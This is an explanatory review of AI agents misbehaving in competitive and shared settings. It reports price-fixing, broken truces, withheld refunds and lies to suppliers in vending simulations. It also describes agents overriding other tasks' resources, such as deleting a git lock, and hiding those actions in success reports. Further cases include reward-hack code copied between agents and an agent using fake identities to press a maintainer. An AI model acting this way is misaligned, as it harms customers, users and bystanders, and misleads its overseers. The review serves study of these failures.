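The Arena is the competitive version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test for single models. In that test, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses the fee more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, others go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

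In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Under the instructions for the solo test, the model is judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

### From cartels to broken truces

The first widely reported case of price-fixing came in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism reports that it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions one partner in the cartel, while *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), on the fan site Claude World, says that Opus recruited all three competitors.

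The accounts also differ on who paid higher prices when a rival ran out of Kit Kats. TechRadar says Opus raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 per cent, which would have hurt customers. Futurism says Opus sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. Futurism's version fits better with Andon Labs' summary, quoted by Inc., which lists "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation".

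When a customer asked for a refund for an expired Snickers bar, Opus agreed, then decided that "every dollar matters" and never paid. Inc. reports that the refund in one such case was $3.50.

Later models' conduct did not improve steadily. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was not a neutral observer, but he was citing Andon Labs, which later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing than before and none of the earlier deception, but lower earnings. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, Claude Fable 5, a step back. It was the only model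 in its Arena games to start price collusion.

In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 compete against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3. The models emailed one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. But Opus 5 broke far more agreements than either rival. The table combines figures from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and TechFeed, a Japanese news site.

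| | Truces broken | Refunds paid over six games | Final balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $655 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | $8.54 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | not given | about $3,200 |

(TechRepublic and Vending Times both give $11,182 as Opus 5's competitive result, which would have made it the winner. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as its average when it ran a machine alone.)

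Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, so it may have broken more truces partly because it made more. In one case it dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers.

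Opus 5, the model that broke the most promises, did not win, unlike the successful deviators in Diplomacy, and it gained little by ignoring refunds. Sol paid $655 in refunds, which is about $109 a game, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance, while Opus 5 paid about $1.42 a game. If both received similar complaints, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game and still finished roughly $400 behind. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year in the solo test, so models could gain much more by running the business better than by withholding refunds.

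### Who pays for a price truce

A price truce ends a conflict between sellers at customers' expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard economic model from which each side's gains and losses can be calculated. Four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they compete, the equilibrium price is 1.33, while a perfect cartel would charge 2.05. The table shows the sellers' profits and the customers' surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay. In the last row, seller A cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05.

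| | Seller A | Each other seller | All four sellers | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No truce | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Everyone keeps the truce | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| A breaks the truce | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The sellers gain 0.48 from the truce and the customers lose 0.66. The customers' loss is larger because the share of them who buy nothing rises from under 2 per cent to 24 per cent.

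When A breaks the truce, customers get back 0.24 of what they lost. The sellers who keep the truce earn 0.079 each, slightly less than the 0.082 they would have earned without one. Kimi K3 was in a similar position during the week when Opus 5 kept quiet, and probably a worse one, since both its rivals were undercutting it.

The number of broken truces is therefore a poor measure of how much the models harmed customers. A cartel that nobody betrayed would have had no broken truces and cost customers the most. Opus 5's move into wholesaling, which nobody had told it to try, may have been the more worrying tactic for customers in July. TechFeed reports that it offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A competitor that depends on a discount has more reason to keep its prices where the wholesaler wants them than one that has only promised to by email.

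### Reports to management

The July simulation also let sellers report problems to management, which never intervened. According to TechRepublic, every message received the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

Reporting a rival therefore neither helped the seller who reported nor hurt the rival. The wording didn't rule out action, so the channel might have discouraged some misconduct at first, but a model that saw several reports lead to no action had good reason to stop worrying about it. The sellers with the most to hide benefited most. Customers could email complaints to the seller, but in one game Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring such emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

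Whether a working channel would have helped customers depends on which rule management enforced. If management had upheld complaints about broken truces, it would have been enforcing the sellers' cartel. In Lee's market, forcing seller A back to 2.05 would take 0.24 from customers, while breaking up a truce that all the sellers were keeping would give them 0.66.

There is some evidence that enforcement works better than instructions. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which language models competed by choosing how much to sell. An external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

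### Three models that did not collude

In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

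However, all three models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, without success. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched that price and so may have given up as much as 35 cents per soda.

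GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok lied to competitors as well, refused most refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Both models harmed suppliers and customers. Opus 5 had already invented rival quotes in July, and Opus 5.5 still refused refunds in September, though customers were probably better off without the cartels.

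### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without discussing them. Lee tested this by giving language models control of the four sellers. The models set prices simultaneously for 200 rounds and could see everyone's prices from the previous 20 rounds, but could not communicate. Lee prompted each model to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and ran every combination 20 times.

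The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. In the middle column, 0 per cent is the profit under competition and 100 per cent is a perfect cartel's profit. Customers would get 1.02 under competition and 0.36 under a cartel.

| Sellers | Price | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 |
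| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.57 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 0.81 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.98 |

Competition was not always the cause of low profits. The GPT sellers let prices drift above even the cartel price, so they earned little and their customers did badly too. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00, which left each seller with less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

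Mixing different models did not reliably bring prices down. The market with one seller from each model was close to competitive, but the market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closer to a perfect cartel than markets with four Gemini or four Claude sellers. The evidence for individual pairs of models is weak, because none differed from the single-model markets by a statistically significant amount after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

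The seller that kept prices up was often not the one that profited most. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small gap shifted profit from Gemini to DeepSeek, by more than a quarter of the extra profit each seller would make in a cartel. Gemini let the gap persist. After round 30, it responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22 per cent of the time. Lee points out that a regulator who looked for the price leader would find the firm that had gained least. Across the pairings, DeepSeek did best, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee says the order was the same in the market with one seller of each model, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there.

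Whether this is collusion is debatable. In the classic explanation of collusion, sellers avoid cutting prices because they expect others to retaliate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that language models take the risk of price wars into account. But Gemini and Claude seldom retaliated once prices had settled, so they may just have kept a price that seemed to work. Customers pay the same either way, but a law that requires proof of an agreement would be hard to apply.

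### Prompts, simulated customers and suspected tests

One objection to the Vending-Bench results is that the models were following Andon Labs' instructions, so refusing a refund was obedience rather than specification gaming. The score was the bank balance, and at least one model had harsher instructions. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. The objection seems right if Andon Labs only wanted to find out which model could make the most money. If it also wanted a model to run an acceptable business, as its criticism of lying and collusion suggests, the bank balance left out much of what it wanted.

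The prompt does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since models with the same goal behaved differently. Sol, for example, paid its customers $655 in July and still won. But how people set up such agents also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices ranging from near the monopoly level to the competitive equilibrium, depending on the set-up. Prices tended to be competitive when agents saw their rivals' prices and a summary of past prices. It is less clear how much an explicit prohibition would help. The ban on collusion failed in the quantity-setting experiment, but TechRepublic cites another benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced models' worst behaviour.

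Another objection is that no real customers lost money, and Fable 5 reasoned that its customers were simulated. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same. Lee also cites evidence from real markets, though it doesn't involve language models. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

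Results also depend on the test. Five days before Andon Labs published its July findings, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model may be honest in an ordinary audit but less honest when competing for money.

Models that suspect a test are a harder problem. In a solo run reported in November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs says caution was only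 part of the reason for Claude's low ranking.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It may ignore customers because it thinks they are not real, or treat them well because it thinks someone is checking. The models did not collude in September, which is encouraging, but four games cannot show which of them would also refuse to collude if they thought no one was watching.

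### Project Deal: losing without a loophole

A market can leave some people worse off even if no agent cheats. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market the company ran among its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting the volunteers again.

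Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods only after one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The losses from having a weaker agent were therefore hypothetical, although the agents were negotiating over real people's belongings.

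In the mixed runs, participants with Opus made about two more deals than those with Haiku. Anthropic compared items that sold at least twice across the four runs and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences were about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

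If the two effects add up, they nearly cancel when both sides have Haiku, and the price is only 23 cents lower than between two Opus agents. People therefore lost money on a deal mainly because the other side's agent was better than theirs. Someone with Haiku may still have gained from every deal compared with not trading, but gained less than they would have with an agent as good as the other side's.

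The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. A person who sells a bike for $38 has little reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered for a pilot and may have been more forgiving than ordinary customers.

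Telling an agent to bargain harder did not help either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for the same tactics did not pay significantly less.

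## Coding and research agents in shared workspaces

Unlike sellers in a market, coding and research agents usually have no rivals. But they increasingly share computers, calendars and code with people and other agents, so an agent can still finish its work at someone else's expense. Agents can also learn from one another how to cheat.

### Taking what another task is using

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 test cases in which an agent's task needs something that another task is already using. In one, a user asks the agent to train a model on a graphics processor that another program is using. In another, the user wants an eight-seat meeting room, but a different team has the only suitable one for its regular meeting. Most cases involve computer resources such as disk space, files and network ports, but 20 come from everyday life.

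Each case runs in a sandbox, where mistakes cannot affect anything outside. The existing task starts and does measurable work before the agent receives the user's request. Xie and colleagues ran every case beforehand to check that the conflict was real. The requested task had to succeed when the resource was free, fail or slow down while the existing task held it, and succeed again once the resource was released.

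The agent is technically able to stop the existing task, but doesn't know who owns it or whether it may stop it. Under Xie and colleagues' standard for good behaviour, the agent should look for a way to do both tasks and, if there is none, explain the conflict and let the user decide.

The researchers tested 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, four GPT models and seven Qwen models. Each model ran in one or more of three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode). A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its instructions. The table shows two measures. "Interference" means that the agent deliberately acted against the existing task's hold on the resource. A language model judged this by reading the full log. "Takeover" means that the new task succeeded and the existing one failed an automatic health check.

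| What the tasks compete for | Interference | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something only one can hold, such as a port or a room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Shared files or settings that either can overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or a reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| A limited supply, such as disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Speed, such as processor time or bandwidth | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| All cases | 57.1% | 44.5% |

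Agents interfered least when both tasks could keep running, but more slowly. Across all combinations of model and harness, takeover rates ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code.

### Noticing the conflict and going ahead

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs without extra instructions. They interfered in 68.5 per cent of the runs where they recognised it and 36.1 per cent of the others. This difference doesn't show that recognising a conflict made agents more likely to interfere, because the judge counted only deliberate interference, which is easier to establish when an agent has written that the resource is in use. But ignorance of the conflict cannot explain most of the interference, since agents had recognised it in 77.7 per cent of the runs where they interfered.

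In 65.6 per cent of the runs where agents told the user about the conflict, they interfered before the user could decide. They stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4 per cent of those runs. In 31.9 per cent of the deliberate takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent reported success in its final answer without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. For example, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled the other team's meeting and told the user only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations, which gave the user no reason to contact the other team.

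The cases with locks come closest to specification gaming, because people introduced locks to prevent conflicts. Git, which tracks versions of code, creates a lock file while it works so that a second process cannot change the same data. One agent found such a file and wrote, "Let me clear the lock file and try again". It deleted the lock while the other process was still working, then took over. The new process passed Git's check for a lock, but neither process was protected from the other's changes. People normally delete a lock left behind by a crash, which may be why the agent treated the deletion as routine.

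Other agents chose actions that looked reversible. GLM-5.3 paused the programs that were using the processor, called this "less destructive", and resumed them later. Pausing a program is better than killing it, but its owner still loses time, and a program that has to respond by a deadline may fail. Based on individual runs, Xie and colleagues suggest that apparent reversibility makes interference easier to justify. They did not measure how often this happened.

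Asking agents to avoid affecting existing tasks lowered the takeover rate slightly, to 38.2 per cent, while telling them that they could stop local processes raised it by about six percentage points. Neither instruction much changed how often agents recognised the conflict, so the instructions affected what agents did after recognising it.

How much the harness matters is less clear. The same model, given the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, made different decisions about whether to interfere 17.9 per cent of the time. In one case, a model in Claude Code refused to stop the existing program without authorisation, but in OpenCode it went ahead. But most combinations ran only once, and some of the disagreement must be chance. If a model would interfere nine times out of ten in either harness, two runs would still disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time.

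Some differences look too large for that. Qwen3.7-Flash interfered in 41.4 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 68.6 per cent in OpenCode. But its takeover rates were nearly equal, at 46.8 and 49.2 per cent, so the harness may have affected how clearly the model's intentions appeared in the logs more than how much damage the model did.

These tests harmed no one outside the sandbox, since the existing tasks were scripts. In an ordinary office, the same behavior would harm whoever had booked the room or started the other program. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

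### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent could retaliate against the others, unlike the existing tasks in ClashBench. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

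Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. A run could end with one agent locking the others out, all but one giving up, or a truce. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truce count makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of its runs one agent first won by force and only later let the others back in.

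In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the different versions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments.

The contest ended the conflict, as intended. However, the Rust agent had tried to bias the rule in its own favor while the three agents were still negotiating it, so it had no need to look for a loophole afterwards. In a real company, the losers would include the people who had asked for the other two languages, since they, like the customers of a price cartel, had no part in the agreement.

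Agents also got in each other's way without any hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. As in Ethereum's open bidding wars, each agent had a reason to keep trying, and the combined traffic used up what they were competing for.

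### How a rejected cheat can still spread

Agents that share a record of finished work can also copy each other's exploits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, analysis and predictions in advance. About four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

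Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed a test or reported the problem, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the faulty test.

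In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because one test was faulty, the check rejected correct programs and accepted programs that cheated. The Luna agents' cheating rates in the table come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

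| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Empty record | 6% |
| Empty record, plus a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat with no label and no such sentence | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line reporting that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

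The acceptance sentence alone was enough to start the cheating. It described how the check worked without lifting the ban, but many agents seem to have treated it as permission. Some also cited a teammate's acceptance as their reason for copying a cheat.

A cheat in the record also shows agents how to pass, so permission is only part of the explanation. The clearest evidence is the rise from 6 to 64 per cent between the first and third rows, where nothing told agents that anyone had approved the cheat. A "rejected" label removes the approval but leaves the code visible, and agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat worked, whatever its label. Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat simply labelled rejected, though far fewer than when it was labelled accepted.

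Seeing honest work rejected had a similar effect. In one experiment with no cheats in the record, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Agents could learn from the failures that honest code would not pass, but not how to cheat.

The 34 per cent in the last row is harder to interpret. It is well above the 6 per cent who cheated with an empty record, which suggests that agents learned a good deal from the rejected cheats, but it is almost the same as the 33 per cent who cheated after reading only the acceptance sentence. Review by an AI also seems to have discouraged copying more than a plain "rejected" label did, perhaps because agents expected the reviewer to read their code too.

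The effect of a single accepted cheat varied widely between models. It raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. This advantage does not extend to all Claude models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

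### Warnings that come too late

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, and 82 per cent did when the record showed the cheat as already accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no warning was posted, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

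Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

The habit did not always carry over to new work. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

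Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and sending warnings before that happens. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this. The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Only the task's owner lost anything here, by getting code deliberately written to give a wrong answer. Honest agents had their correct work rejected, but the rejection had no consequences. In a real team it could, because whoever assigns the work may rely on such results. Hu and colleagues found that agents that assigned tasks could come to favour teammates that cheated.

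### A hundred agents and a shared library

A cheat spread among research agents at Google DeepMind without anyone planting it. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the researchers gave 100 agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The instructions prohibited cheating on penalty of zero credit, but only the automatic grader enforced them. Every proof that passed went into a shared library for the other agents to study.

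The agents legitimately solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through the library and used up the remaining problems. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter objected by checking others' proofs, refusing to take part or filing complaints. Vaid notes that the objectors lacked the tools to stop the spread.

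The library was meant to help agents build on each other's successes, but it spread the exploit in the same way. The researchers did not get the real proofs they wanted. The honest agents were presumably harmed too, because the false solutions left them no problems to work on.

### A real software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer, who had nothing to do with its task, to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though dealing with the agent must have taken up some of the maintainer's time. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*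 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

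## What mathematics says about rules that cannot be gamed

In most cases so far, people learned of a loophole only after somebody had used it. It would be better to start with a rule that nobody can gain by gaming. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if each participant does best by being honest about what it wants, whatever the others do. Such rules exist, but the proofs rest on assumptions that often fail when several agents act together.

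### An auction that makes honesty pay

The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If three people value a painting at 10, 8 and 3 and bid honestly, the first wins and pays 8.

A bidder's own bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay if they do. Suppose the highest rival bid is 8. Someone who values the painting at 10 gains 2 with any bid above 8, but would gain nothing by bidding 7. Someone who values it at 6 could win by bidding 9, but would pay 8 and lose 2. Neither can do better than bidding their true value, and they don't need to guess what the others will do.

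Now suppose the first two bidders collude and the second stays out. The first still wins but pays 3 instead of 8, and the two can share the 5 that the seller loses. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009) explains why such a deal holds. The first bidder still bids 10, so the second could win only by bidding more than that, and would pay 10 for a painting it values at 8. The rule that makes honest bidding safe for one bidder therefore also makes collusion safe for two. If winners paid their own bids, the first bidder would have to bid just over 3 to profit from the deal, and the second could betray it by bidding 4.

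In either case, the painting goes to the person who values it most, and only the seller loses. When a seller offers several items, collusion can also hurt an honest bidder. In the extended version of Vickrey's auction, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two radio licences in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. The first bidder values the pair at $2 billion and has no use for just one. The second and third each want one licence and value it at $0.5 billion. If the second and third each bid $2 billion instead, they win both licences and pay nothing. According to the bids, the other bidders would get $2 billion in value with or without either of these two, so neither appears to reduce what the others get.

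| In billions of dollars | Everyone bids honestly | Second and third collude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller receives | 1 | 0 |
| First bidder gains | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third each gain | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

Neither bidder could do this alone. If only the second bidder exaggerated, it would pay $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. But a single company that wanted both licences could do it by bidding under two names.

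These problems disappear if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, but the first bidder here needs both. Ausubel and Milgrom present a theorem showing that, under weak assumptions, this rule is the only one based on reported values that makes honesty the best strategy, gives the items to those who value them most and charges losers nothing. Otherwise, then, a designer can remove the problems only by giving up one of these properties.

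Bidders can also game the rules around an auction. In the 2000s, Russian auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders, presumably to ensure some competition. Marshall and Marx found that many of the auctions with exactly two bidders ended after a single bid, and that many of the participants in those auctions never won a lease. It looks as if one company had registered twice or found someone to register alongside it. Marshall and Marx suggest that sellers consider hiding who has registered, which makes it harder for a cartel to check that its members are keeping their promises, but secrecy can also help a corrupt auctioneer.

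Sellers can cheat too, by having someone place fake bids for them. In the painting auction, a fake bid of 9 would make the honest winner pay 1 more. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors were such "shills", and notes that much of auction theory relies on enforcement outside the auction to deal with collusion and cheating sellers.

### Voting on three or more options

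Vickrey's proof also assumes that bidders care only about what they get and what they pay. Voters may have any preferences, which makes strategy-proof rules much rarer. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly.

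For example, three teams share a computer and vote on which of four jobs runs first. A team's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and its last 0. Team 1 honestly ranks the jobs A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them C, B, D, A.

| | A | B | C | D | Runs first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team 1 votes honestly | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | C |
| Team 1 votes B, A, D, C | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | B |

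Team 1 gets its second choice instead of its third, and the other two teams lose their first choice. If Team 2 anticipates this, it can move B to the bottom of its own ranking, and C wins again. The result then depends partly on which team best predicts how the others will vote.

The theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise or whether voters know enough to use them. It also has exceptions. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, and so is drawing one ballot at random and following it, although few groups would want to make important decisions that way.

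A more useful exception applies when the options lie on a line and each voter prefers options closer to their ideal. Suppose five fishing crews want catch limits of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the rule picks the middle one, 7. The crew that wants 10 gains nothing by asking for 50, because the middle value would still be 7. A group of crews cannot raise the limit by lying unless at least one crew that wanted 7 or less asks for more than 7, and that crew would be worse off. But side payments could make up for its loss, and the rule doesn't protect anyone without a vote, such as a newcomer to the fishery.

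### When a proxy reward is safe

A reinforcement learning agent doesn't vote or bid on its reward. Its designers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent can safely optimise one. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) be the average total reward that policy *π* earns under one reward function, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) the total under another. The two functions are "hackable" if there are policies *π* and *π*′ with

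*J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) < *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*′) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) > *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*′)

In other words, switching from *π* to *π*′ improves the score on one measure and worsens it on the other. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a better proxy score can never make the true result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic, worth 1, than for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2 together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all.

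The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only proxy rewards that cannot be gamed are trivial ones, which give every policy the same score, and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, there is always a proxy that cannot be gamed and is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap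 in the finite-list result, which fails in a special case where the policies differ from one another in only one respect.

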